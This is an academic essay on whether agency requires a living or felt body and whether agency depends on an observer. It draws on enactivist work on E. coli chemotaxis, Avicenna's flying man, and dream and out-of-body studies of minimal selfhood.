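# Whether agency requires an embodied self, and how observers attribute agency to systems

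## The two questions and the distinctions they need

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals rather than merely be moved by outside forces. A bird flying into the wind has agency, unlike a leaf carried by the same wind. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists, anthropologists and AI researchers all use the term, but they disagree about two questions. The first is whether a system must have a physical body, and a sense of self that comes from having that body, before it can act in any meaningful way. The second is whether being an agent is a fact about the system itself or depends on who describes, measures or judges it.

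Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a program that buys its user a cinema ticket. It looks up the showings, checks the reviews, takes account of what the user has liked before, and pays. One person may hold that this program is not an agent, whatever anyone thinks of it, because it has no living body to look after. Another may hold that agents don't need bodies, and that whether the program is one depends on where an observer draws the program's boundary and what the observer counts as a goal.

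The answers in these two positions can also be combined differently. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for agency in how a system processes information, and require that its rules for transforming input change with its past activity. The system can consist of neurons or silicon, yet they object to any account that turns agency into "a property of perspective". People can also agree that the living body is the place to start and still disagree about the observer. *Living systems* compares two closely related schools in the study of life and cognition that start from the body but differ on whether the language of purpose and agency belongs in a scientific description of organisms.

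The question about observers arose before the question about bodies. Weber and Varela (2002) write in *Life after Kant* that it has been customary since Kant to regard the purposes of organisms as something the observer adds. Modern philosophy of action, which took shape with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson around 1960, dealt with a different problem, namely what makes a human movement an intentional action. Meanwhile, cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, extended talk of goals to devices. This raised the same doubt about whether the observer adds the goals, and in 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The question about bodies came from biology and robotics. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela characterised living things as systems that produce their own parts, and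 around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent system needs sensors and motors to connect it to the physical world. The biological work led to enactivism, the view that mind and agency arise from the activity by which a living body maintains itself and deals with its surroundings. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces enactivism's later interest in values and norms to Weber and Varela's paper. By then, AI researchers had organised their own field around the word "agent". The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions.

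### What people mean by agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that agency is everywhere in a very broad sense, because things act on one another whenever they enter into causal relations, as detergent acts on a stain. Nobody disputes this sense, and little depends on it. The word also has four narrower senses, and much apparent disagreement comes from people using different ones.

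The least demanding kind of agency is goal-directed behaviour. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to anchor itself. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path, but nothing in the grain directs it toward a result. Chai and Railton treat this kind of agency as varying by degree along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. The larva rates low on these dimensions, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent".

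Action done for reasons requires more, and it is what most philosophers of action have studied. On Anscombe's test, a person acts intentionally if she can answer "Why?" from her own point of view. Suppose she turns on a light and alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's account, she has done one thing, which is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". The standard theory adds that her beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson showed why the way matters with the example of a climber who intends to let go of the rope that holds his companion. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and his companion falls, as he intended, but he has not acted.

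In examples like the climber, the person is plainly an agent, and the question is whether a particular movement was an action. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates this question from the prior one of whether a system can act at all. Philosophers could skip the prior question when writing about healthy adult humans, but they can't when writing about infants, animals and machines.

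The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action, as distinct from actually being its author. One account derives this feeling from motor control. On this view, the brain predicts the result of a movement and compares the prediction with sensory feedback, and a match produces the feeling of having done it. The account now looks like a partial explanation at best. The psychologist Daniel Wegner collected cases in which the feeling and the action did not match. He concluded from them that conscious intentions do not cause actions. Philosophers have heavily criticised that inference, but the cases are enough to show that someone may feel in control without being so, or act without the feeling.

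Responsibility is another distinct concept. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) observes that judges treat a premeditated crime quite differently from accidental harm by a sleepwalker, even though a human body caused the harm in both cases. But not every society ties responsibility to the person's state of mind. *Agency* (Vorhölter, 2024) reports that participants in Samoan political assemblies attend to what someone in a given role ought to do or has promised, and usually avoid speculating about why an individual fell short.

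Current writing about AI mostly uses "agency" in the goal-directed sense. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes the AI community's conditions for agency as significantly looser than those for human agency, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) cautions software engineers that "agentic" in their field and "agency" in ethics mean rather different things. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) requires much more for agency, including an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, an alternative outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. It concludes that AI systems have no agency, "at least not in a meaningful sense". Chai and Railton could accept a fair part of this account without withdrawing what they attribute to the vacuum cleaner.

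### What "meaningful" adds

The qualifier "meaningful" has no agreed definition. *AI Narrative Breakdown* uses it to mark off the full set of human attributes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use it differently. They note that any system with outputs can look as if it pursues a goal, and that one could even credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They count a goal as meaningful if it survives some principle for excluding such trivial cases, and that principle need not involve consciousness or responsibility.

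This report's working definition of meaningful agency is agency in which the goals are the system's own and success or failure matters to it. This is narrower than the second use and broader than the first. The definition doesn't refer to a body or an observer, so it leaves both disputes open.

An agent's "own" goals can't mean goals without any outside source, because people get many of their aims from evolution, parents and employers. List makes a parallel point about free will, that no judge requires defendants to have controlled the whole process that formed their character. Chai and Railton write that, for now, the humans who operate AI systems mostly set the end goals, and the systems are free only in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. The outside source of those end goals doesn't by itself show that the systems lack goals of their own. Theories of agency differ on what else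 ownership might consist in.

"Matters to it" can be meant in a thin or a thick sense. In the thin sense, failure damages or ends the system, as when a cell finds no food. In the thick sense, the system cares whether it fails. Some writers think intelligence requires neither. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) says that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. That may well be right about intelligence, but such an algorithm would still lack meaningful agency as defined above, however capable it was.

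### Four senses of having a body

"Embodied" is at least as ambiguous. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguished six notions of it in cognitive science and AI, and usage still varies. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) counts a purely virtual form as embodiment but excludes web-based agents with no visual form, whereas Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for spatial presence in the physical world. The dispute about agency depends mainly on four senses, which partly overlap with Ziemke's (his list does not include the felt body).

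Physical realisation is the weakest sense of embodiment, requiring only that some physical thing implements the system. Nearly everything has a body in this sense, including the ticket-buying program, which runs on a server. Ziemke discusses a proposal on which a thing is embodied if it and its surroundings can disturb each other. This includes a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, since the wind buffets it and it diverts the wind. If agency needs a body only in this sense, the requirement excludes little besides immaterial beings.

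A sensorimotor body consists of sensors and effectors that link a system to its surroundings in a feedback loop. The robot vacuum has one because it detects dust, moves, and detects the result. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) puts this closed loop of perception, cognition and action at the core of embodied intelligence, and treats the shape of the body and the limits of its motors as constraints on what the system can learn. It is not always clear what counts as a sensorimotor body. Ziemke declined to make this a separate category because it is hard to say what distinguishes a sensor from any other channel of influence. Chai and Railton describe smart glasses that watch a task and give instructions while the wearer does the physical work, so the glasses perhaps have only the sensing half of a sensorimotor body.

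The felt body is a person's body as they experience it. A dentist can inspect a patient's tooth but cannot feel the patient's toothache. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, the philosopher understood the body in this sense as a lived "here" from which everything else is "there", and as the place of sensations that only the person concerned can feel. Schmitz, in *the felt body ('Leib')*, contrasts it with the body as an object that one observes and uses. Many who say that agency needs an embodied self mean a minimal self, the simplest form of self-awareness, before memory, personality or life story, and they locate it in the felt body.

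A living body maintains itself through its own activity and falls apart if that activity stops. Maturana and Varela contrasted organisms with artefacts such as cars. The processes that make up a cell produce the components that carry out those processes, whereas a factory produces the parts of a car. A car also stays intact when it isn't running.

Something can have a body in one of these senses but not in another. A person under deep anaesthesia keeps a living body but loses the felt one for a few hours. The vacuum cleaner has a sensorimotor body but no living one. "Agency needs a body" is therefore several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

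### Three claims about observers

"Agency is in the eye of the beholder" also covers several claims. The mildest is that people use cues, such as the way a thing moves, to detect agents. Sims (2019), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, argues that the adult concept of an agent grows out of a simple mindreading mechanism that disposes people to treat agents as a distinct class. Someone who thinks agency doesn't depend on observers can accept all of this, because people can be wrong about which things are agents. List distinguishes an indicator of a property from the property itself with the example of a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but does not constitute the ability. He regards success with the intentional stance (Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires) as an indicator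 of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as the definition.

Abel and colleagues go further and hold that agency depends on a reference frame, the set of choices an observer must make before asking whether a system is an agent. Their frame has four parts: a boundary around the system; a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions; a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones; and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. This frame-relativity resembles that of speed. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 125 relative to the track. Neither figure is the real one, but 50 would be wrong in both frames. Likewise, two observers with different frames can disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without either being mistaken, but once they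 agree on a frame, the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on their opinions.

The boldest claim, about constitution, is that being treated as an agent makes something an agent. Some facts do work this way. A couple becomes married when a priest pronounces them so, and a banknote is money because people accept it as money. In anthropology, Vorhölter cites an influential definition of agency as "the socio-culturally mediated capacity to act", and describes how Sherpas in Nepal make sense of deaths on the mountain through relations among remote gods, ordinary humans and harmful demons. Such examples show that people in different places recognise different agents, but not that recognition creates them, since some of those people may be wrong. The constitution claim needs the further premise that there is nothing more to being an agent than being recognised as one in a community's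 practices.

One way to tell which claim someone is making is to ask whether everyone could be wrong about which things are agents. If people only detect agency, they could all be wrong. If agency is relative to a frame, they could still all be wrong if they fixed a frame and then misapplied it. If being treated as an agent makes something an agent, a whole community can't be wrong about who its agents are, just as it can't be wrong about what it uses for money.

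## What a bacterium shows about agency and the living body

Bacteria swam toward food long before anyone existed to recognise them as agents, so they are a natural first case for people who think that agency is a fact about a system and begins with the living body. The best-studied bacterium is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It has a living body, and its receptors and motors also give it a sensorimotor body. It has no nervous system, and nobody has found evidence that it has a felt body.

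### How *E. coli* climbs a sugar gradient

*E. coli* swims by turning six to eight flagella, rigid filaments that work like corkscrews. When the motors at their base turn counterclockwise, the filaments gather into a bundle and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell, which cannot steer, "tumbles" and ends up pointing in a new and largely random direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives an average of about 1 second for a run and 0.1 second for a tumble.

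The bacterium also can't sense which direction the sugar is in. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains that most bacteria are too small to detect a difference in concentration between one end of the body and the other. They detect changes over time instead. *Sugar Influx Sensing by the Phosphotransferase System of Escherichia coli* (Somavanshi, Ghosh and Sourjik, 2016) describes two ways *E. coli* does this for glucose, through a receptor called Trg and through the machinery that carries the sugar into the cell. When the glucose concentration rises, both reduce the activity of CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. Phosphorylated CheY makes the cell tumble, so with less of it the cell tumbles less and its current run lasts longer.

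To respond to a rise in concentration, the cell needs some trace of the earlier concentration. Its receptors provide one, as Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015) explain in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. Two further enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, at four or five sites on each of the main types. Added methyl groups make a receptor more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant, but this adjustment lags by a few seconds. The methyl groups therefore reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the attractant on the receptor reflects the concentration now. If the concentration stops rising, the methyl groups catch up and the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate. Runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it, so over many runs the cell drifts toward the sugar.

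### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) ask what would make a bacterium an agent rather than just a complicated moving object. They start by loosely describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. From this they draw three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

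An individual is a system that sets the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. An individual, by contrast, is a network of processes in which each process depends on another, enables another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an observer can't be what makes an agent an individual, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on. This regress shows that some individuals must set their own boundaries, but it is less clear whether it shows that every agent must.

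Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its own activity. The obvious ways of making this precise fail. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can one always find the agent by measuring which side has more influence on the other, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through nearly the same motion. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

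dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)  
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)  
Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, the system changes part of those conditions during some interval, as the diver does by jumping. For *E. coli*, p could be the direction in which the flagella turn. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable.

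Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they are not actions because no such standard applies to them. A system's need can also be met without that system acting, as when a cat warms her kitten.

*E. coli* seems to meet all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that holds the metabolism together. The bacterium changes its own swimming pattern. These changes can go well or badly for the bacterium, because it eventually dies if it fails to find nutrients.

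The norms are complicated, however, by the fact that Barandiaran and colleagues classify as an agent a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and for decades biologists thought that the swimming of *E. coli* did not. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts Julius Adler's 1969 finding that the species swims toward some chemicals it can't use and ignores some that it can. Krembel and colleagues used an attractant that the cells don't metabolise, a variant of the amino acid aspartate, and colonies with intact receptors spread about twice as far toward it as away from it. *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, by Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, adopts the description of glucose as, for the bacterium, an "object worth pursuing" and not a neutral chemical, but the aspartate variant has the same effect on the swimming even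 though it is worth nothing to the cell.

Later evidence suggests that metabolism can affect how *E. coli* swims. Egbert and colleagues cite work in which the cell's response to oxygen, glycerol and some other substances depends on what its metabolism does with them. Somavanshi and colleagues found that cells with no previous exposure to sugars take up each nutrient roughly in proportion to how fast they can grow on it, and that this uptake influences tumbling. The species probably uses both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent mechanisms. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, deny that a system acts if a poorly connected subsystem drives its movement, and give metabolism-independent swimming as their example. On that view, whether a particular swim is an action depends on which mechanism produced it. On a more lenient reading, swimming toward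 a useless chemical is a mistake, and only a system with norms can make mistakes.

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, the vapour burns, and the burning supplies more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame arguably counts as an individual, although how many processes it contains depends on how finely one describes it. Stapleton and Froese doubt that a tornado produces itself, because it presumably only rearranges air that is already there. A flame is harder to exclude for this reason, since burning creates new substances, including some that keep the reaction going. It more clearly fails the asymmetry condition. Some conditions are better than others for keeping the flame burning, but it does nothing to bring them about. When oxygen runs short, the flame shrinks, but nothing in it detects the decline and changes how it draws in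 air.

Unlike the flame, a guided missile detects its target, compares its heading with the target's position and moves its fins to correct the difference. It does this far more precisely than *E. coli* swims toward sugar. But its parts don't depend on one another's activity to keep existing, and they can sit idle in a depot for years. Its goal also comes from the people who built and launched it. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not even a good model of an agent. The missile is a particularly clear case because hitting its target destroys it.

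### The argument from self-maintenance

The flame has an existence that it could lose but doesn't regulate anything. The missile regulates its course, but not in order to stay in existence. Enactivists hold that the bacterium is an agent because its regulation serves its own continued existence, and from this they argue that agency needs a living body. The argument has the following steps:

1. A system has meaningful agency only if it has goals of its own.
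2. A goal is the system's own only if something is at stake for the system in whether it reaches the goal.
3. Something is at stake for a system only if the system must maintain itself by its own activity.
4. A system that must maintain itself in this way is a living body.
5. Therefore, meaningful agency needs a living body.

The first two steps explain what it means for a system to have its own goals and for failure to matter to it. The link between stakes and self-maintenance depends on what enactivists call precariousness. A cell's components constantly break down, and the cell lasts only as long as its activity replaces them. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow its orbit, the cell therefore has something it ought to do, whatever it is actually doing and whatever an observer wants.

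Self-production alone gives only a crude norm, because a cell is either alive or not. Stapleton and Froese follow Ezequiel Di Paolo in adding a second requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system responds to whether its condition is improving or worsening, before it reaches the point of falling apart. With adaptivity, some survivable conditions can be better for a cell than others, which explains why a cell might leave a place that is not yet killing it.

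Enactivists disagree about whether a self-maintaining agent must have a living body. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency whenever an organism must regulate its interactions with its surroundings, but they deny that life is necessary. They allow that the processes that sustain one another in an agent might instead be patterns of brain activity, sensorimotor loops or social habits. Stapleton and Froese hold that every genuine agent has a biological body.

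### From sensing the body to subjectivity

If *E. coli* is an agent, agency doesn't require a minimal self, at least if having a minimal self involves being aware of one's own body. Stapleton and Froese accept this. They call a single cell "affective" in the sense that its internal condition gives things in its surroundings a positive or negative value, and they don't claim that it consciously feels anything. Their account of subjectivity concerns what changes when bodies become large.

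In a single cell, the chemistry that keeps the cell alive is close to the chemistry that moves it. An animal with many cells has more internal conditions to regulate, and a change in one part takes time to affect another. The nervous system connects these distant parts. It also provides interoception, the sensing of the body's inner state. Stapleton and Froese use the neuroscientist A. D. Craig's broad definition of interoception, which includes pain, temperature and light touch as well as signals from the internal organs, because all of them travel along the same tracts in the spinal cord.

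Craig's work also links the body's signals to action. Some threats to the body can't be handled by internal adjustment alone. Someone who is cold may shiver, for example, but if shivering isn't enough, they have to move somewhere warmer. In such cases, the signals reach a part of the brain that helps start movement and another that registers sensation, so the person both feels cold and wants to get warm. In primates, the signals continue to the anterior insula, a region whose activity consistently accompanies subjective feelings.

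The last step is an argument from experience. An animal that senses its own condition perceives its body as well as living through it, and how the animal feels begins to guide what it does. Stapleton and Froese say that at this point the self, "at least in a minimal embodied form", has become one of the concerns that motivate action. They regard this as a different kind of agency, not necessarily more of it. They also think human subjectivity needs other people and a culture.

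The anatomy makes it plausible that feeling and bodily regulation are closely connected in primates. It doesn't show that sensing the body produces a subject, since activity that accompanies feelings might contribute to them without being enough to produce them. A simpler objection is that a laptop measures its own temperature and battery charge and changes its behaviour accordingly, but few people would call it a subject. Stapleton and Froese can reply that nothing is at stake for the laptop, so its measurements have no value for it. Their account of subjectivity then depends again on the claim that only a self-maintaining system has anything at stake.

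### Other sources of norms

The weakest part of the enactive argument is the claim that only living things can have something to lose. It is easy to accept that a cell has something to lose because it must feed itself, but much harder to show that nothing nonliving could.

One alternative is an evolutionary account, on which a receptor ought to lead a bacterium to food because ancestral receptors of that type did so, and the cells that had them left more descendants. This explains, without reference to the cell's present metabolism, why swimming toward the useless aspartate variant is an error. Such errors matter in the debate, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats malfunction as a test for any theory of biological norms, since the theory must allow for a part that works but works badly.

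Enactivists reply that a cell's ancestry is not part of its present organisation. They can draw on *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), which derives the norms from how a living system currently maintains itself. If an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell had come together by chance a moment ago, it would have no ancestors, but it would still starve without food. The example is good evidence that a system can have norms without an evolutionary history, though it leaves open whether such a history could also be a source of norms.

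Some behaviour seems to fit evolutionary norms better. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so the sting can't be a way of keeping that bee alive. People also starve themselves for political causes. Barandiaran and colleagues can accommodate such cases because they allow norms to come from self-sustaining patterns other than metabolism, including psychological and cultural ones. A hunger striker may be preserving an identity while harming the body. But if an identity can give an agent something to lose, it is no longer obvious that only a living body can.

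The missile's goal came from its designers, but that alone can't stop it from being the missile's own, since natural selection shaped the bacterium's receptors much as engineers shaped the missile's sensors. The better enactivist reply appeals to the role a goal plays now. Finding food keeps the bacterium in existence, whereas hitting the target does nothing for the missile. By this standard, a designed system could have goals of its own if its continued existence depended on reaching them.

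Learning is a more serious rival, because a system that learns acquires some of its goals through its own activity. Barandiaran and colleagues partly agree. Habits weaken unless they are practised, so a habit can be self-maintaining in their sense, and they suggest that behaviour may serve to maintain habits as well as to keep the body alive. They do not extend this to systems that optimise a function fixed from outside, and many enactivists deny agency to language models because their function is fixed in this way. But animals also learn from rewards they didn't choose, such as the taste of sugar. Enactivists can answer that those rewards usually bear on the animal's survival, while a program that scores badly carries on as before unless someone intervenes. This difference is real, but the two sides disagree about whether it separates systems that have goals from systems that lack them.

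### An artificial system that maintains itself

Someone who accepts that stakes require self-maintenance may still ask whether the system has to be alive. A robot that drives to a charging point when its battery runs low is a poor test of whether it does, because the robot's casing and motors survive a flat battery. *E. coli* can also survive a halt in its metabolism, since laboratories keep it frozen for years and then revive it. But freezing halts the cell's decay too. At gut temperature, a cell whose metabolism had stopped for good would soon break down.

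A computer simulation by Egbert and colleagues comes closer in one respect. It models bacteria in which a simple chemical reaction stands in for the whole metabolism. The reaction produces its own catalyst, and the more catalyst there is, the more likely the simulated cell is to tumble. A cell whose metabolism is working well therefore tumbles on the spot, while a starved one keeps swimming. With no separate sensors, the cells collected near resources they could use and were no longer drawn to a resource when the modellers stopped them from metabolising it. They also moved away from substances that interfered with their metabolism. The model shows that metabolism alone could in principle guide movement toward what a cell needs. It doesn't show that anything was at stake for the simulated cells, because their catalyst was a number in a computer that would have run equally well whether the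 number rose or fell.

Stapleton and Froese would exclude the simulation because they hold that a system's values come from producing and maintaining a particular physical body, and disappear if one considers the organisation apart from that body. They also exclude systems made of inert components, which rules out most existing robots. But they don't require carbon chemistry. A machine that really produced and maintained itself would count as an agent, though they would call it "an artificial biological system" because it would meet their criteria for life.

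This reply preserves the conclusion that agency needs a living body, but weakens it by counting as "living" anything that produces and maintains itself, whatever it is made of. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that agents must be familiar kinds of organisms. The disagreement with Barandiaran and colleagues is then partly, but not wholly, about words. They suggest that robots could be used to explore whether self-sustaining habits and patterns of behaviour amount to a new level of autonomy without an underlying metabolism. For Stapleton and Froese, such a robot would still lack the material basis that values require.

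### Separating a system's purposes from an observer's

All these replies assume that we can distinguish a purpose that belongs to a system from one that an observer reads into it. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to explain how in *Agency at the Interface*. They point out that an observer can describe a simple feedback device mathematically as drawing inferences about its surroundings, even though the inferences exist only in that description. They therefore describe the system and the observer separately.

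In the system itself, they look for a loop in which many small-scale events combine to set a few large-scale variables, which then limit what the small-scale parts do. In *E. coli*, the overall level of phosphorylated CheY reflects many events at the receptors and controls how the flagella move. The observer summarises the same events differently, building a model in which the bacterium behaves as if it were, say, trying to climb the gradient as efficiently as possible.

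Horibe and Suzuki then define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state the system's organisation anticipates and the state that results. *E. coli* normally moves towards sugars, for example, but it reverses and moves away when they are concentrated enough to upset its balance of water or acidity. The external gap is the difference between how the system works and how the observer's model represents it.

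Horibe and Suzuki apply the scheme to a range of systems. A rolling stone has no loop. The governor of a steam engine has a large-scale variable, the angle of its arms, that controls the steam valve, but it doesn't compress information. A program that learns to compress data lacks this kind of control. Deep-learning systems have both features, but Horibe and Suzuki deny that they are agents, because their designers specified the objectives that shaped them. They classify the bacterium as a minimal agent and place humans at the top of the scale.

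Horibe and Suzuki propose distinguishing a system's own purposes from an observer's by changing the environment and watching whether the system reorganises itself in ways that a fixed model would not capture. In one of their examples, *E. coli* links warmth to a lack of oxygen, so a rise in temperature makes it turn down genes for respiration before the oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker link. In another example, a line of fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations acquired mutations that disabled genes for light receptors.

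These examples don't fit the purpose well, because the reorganisation took place in populations over many generations. No single bacterium or fly revised its own organisation. Selection from outside changed how later individuals worked, which is uncomfortably similar to what training does to a deep-learning system.

The external gap also can't be what separates the bacterium from the deep-learning system. Horibe and Suzuki say that even if the observer's model perfectly matched the system's workings, one would still have to know whether the system generated its organisation or a designer imposed it to settle whether the system is an agent. Separating the two cases therefore depends on the distinction between self-generated and imposed goals, which the method was meant to help draw. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that their quantitative measures remain evaluations from outside, and Abel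 and colleagues argue that even conditions such as individuality and normativity depend on the observer's reference frame.

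## Dreamers and patients who lose the felt body

*E. coli* has a living body but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't feel it. Dreamers and some patients, who also have living bodies, report losing all or part of the felt body, either for a few minutes or permanently. Their reports bear on the claim that people must experience themselves as bodies to have a self or to act.

### The flying man

In the eleventh century, the physician and philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown and with a mature mind. The man hovers in a void. He can't see anything, no air brushes his skin, and his limbs don't touch one another. Avicenna argued that this man would affirm without hesitation that he exists, but would not affirm that he has limbs, inner organs or a brain, or any length, width or thickness. Even if he somehow imagined a hand, he would not imagine it as part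 of himself.

Avicenna concluded that the self is distinct from the body because the flying man affirms his self but not his body, but this doesn't follow. A child can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Gallagher (2023) similarly argues in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* that being aware of oneself does not reveal what one is. The flying man might be a body that is aware of itself without knowing that it is a body.

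This reply leaves open a weaker conclusion, that someone could be aware of themselves without being aware of their body. Even this is hard to establish, because it is difficult to stop feeling the body. If a person keeps an arm still and out of sight, the sense of where it is may fade, but it returns as soon as the arm moves. When experimenters numb the nerves of an arm, people may feel a phantom arm. Cutting off sight, sound and touch seems to make people more aware of their heartbeat and breathing, so Avicenna has to stipulate that the man receives no signals from inside his body either. Gallagher raises the possibility that these inner signals help make an experience feel like one's own. If they do, a man without any of them might lack the self-awareness that Avicenna grants him, and readers, who have always had such signals, are poorly placed to judge.

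The flying man also doesn't do anything. Avicenna used this to argue that people don't know themselves through their actions. He added that a person must already be aware of themselves to recognise an action as their own. If Avicenna is right, there can be a self without agency. Testing whether there can be agency without a felt body requires cases in which somebody tries to do something.

### From the whole body to a single point

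In 2009, the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger introduced the term "minimal phenomenal selfhood" in an attempt to make the idea of a minimal self precise enough for experiments. *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?* (Metzinger, 2013) sets out its three original features. The first was identification with the body as a whole, rather than the feeling that a particular hand or foot is one's own. The second was the experience of being at some place and time. The third was a first-person perspective, in the weak, geometrical sense that the visible scene spreads out from a point of origin, normally inside the body one feels. This kind of perspective doesn't require controlling one's attention or thinking about anything.

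Their main evidence came from full-body illusions, which extend a simpler experiment with a rubber hand. *How Action Shapes Body Ownership Momentarily and Throughout the Lifespan* (Liesner, Hinz and Kunde, 2021) describes both. In the rubber-hand experiment, the participant sees a fake hand while their own is hidden, and the experimenter strokes both with a brush. If the strokes are in time, participants tend to report that they feel the brush on the fake hand and that it seems to be theirs. They also judge their real hand to be closer to the fake one than it is. The effect is much weaker or absent if the strokes are out of time. In the full-body version, the participant watches an entire virtual body that is touched, or moves, in time with their own. People then report that the virtual body feels like theirs, and they misjudge where they are.

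These results suggest that people's sense of which body is theirs, and of where they are, depends on the brain matching visual signals with bodily sensations. It is less clear whether the results concern the whole body or the self. The philosopher Adrian Alsmith objected that stroking someone's back might change only how they experience their back, and that the experiments did not measure how far the effect spread. Limanowski (2014), in *What can body ownership illusions tell us about minimal phenomenal selfhood?*, argues that the illusions may alter only the features people ascribe to themselves, such as their appearance and position, and not the subject who does the ascribing. Liesner and colleagues add that participants may feel obliged to give different ratings when the experimenter treats them differently. Even a perfect full-body illusion would start with someone who is awake and full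 of bodily sensations, so it could show that the felt body can move, but not that a self can exist without one.

Metzinger therefore turned to dreams. One dreamer in a study he cites was worrying about an examination and reported "the image of the open book … nothing else". The dreamer mentions no hands holding the book or body in front of it. Somebody still saw the book and worried, and Metzinger takes this somebody to have been located at a point with no size. In such a dream, the dreamer identifies with the point where they are located, so the first of the three original features is no longer separate from the second.

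The philosopher Jennifer Windt had already argued that the third feature also merges with the second, because having a perspective in the most minimal sense is just being somewhere at some time. Metzinger adopts her definition of the minimal self as "transparent self-location in a spatiotemporal frame of reference". "Transparent" means that people experience being somewhere without noticing that their brain is representing them as being there. The revised definition mentions neither a body nor an action. In *Minimal selves, dreaming minds, and sleeping bodies*, Windt adds that if even the sense of location disappears, there is no longer any difference between the dreamer and the dream.

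### How many people report having no body

Some people also seem to lose the felt body during out-of-body experiences, in which they seem to be outside their physical body and often see it from there. Many find themselves in a second body, but others report having none. Metzinger cites a review by the psychologist Carlos Alvarado, in which six studies counted people who had experienced themselves without a body, as "pure consciousness". The figures ranged from 7% to 80%, with a mean of 31% and a median of 21.5%. One or two high figures probably pulled up the mean, and the wide range suggests that the studies weren't all counting the same thing.

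The questionnaires are a likely reason. In a German study, 18.8% of participants called their out-of-body experience bodiless, while 21.9% said they had been in a cloud, in fog or at a point in space. Someone who felt located at a point in space could reasonably have chosen either description. Metzinger suspects that many people who report pure consciousness in fact felt located at a point and described the experience badly. The figures show that bodiless experiences are not very unusual in reports from people who have out-of-body experiences, but they can't be used as a rate.

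It is also debatable whether being at a point counts as having no body or as having the smallest possible one, and Metzinger leaves this open. The second answer would preserve the claim that every self is embodied. But a point has no limbs to move or organs to sense with, and it can't be hungry or injured, so it lacks everything that made the body seem important for agency.

Metzinger concludes that controlling a felt body isn't necessary for experiencing oneself as an agent, because people in these states can still direct their attention and think. He also concludes that the simplest self doesn't need agency of any kind, because the sense of self seems to last even when people neither move nor direct their thoughts. This second conclusion agrees with Avicenna's.

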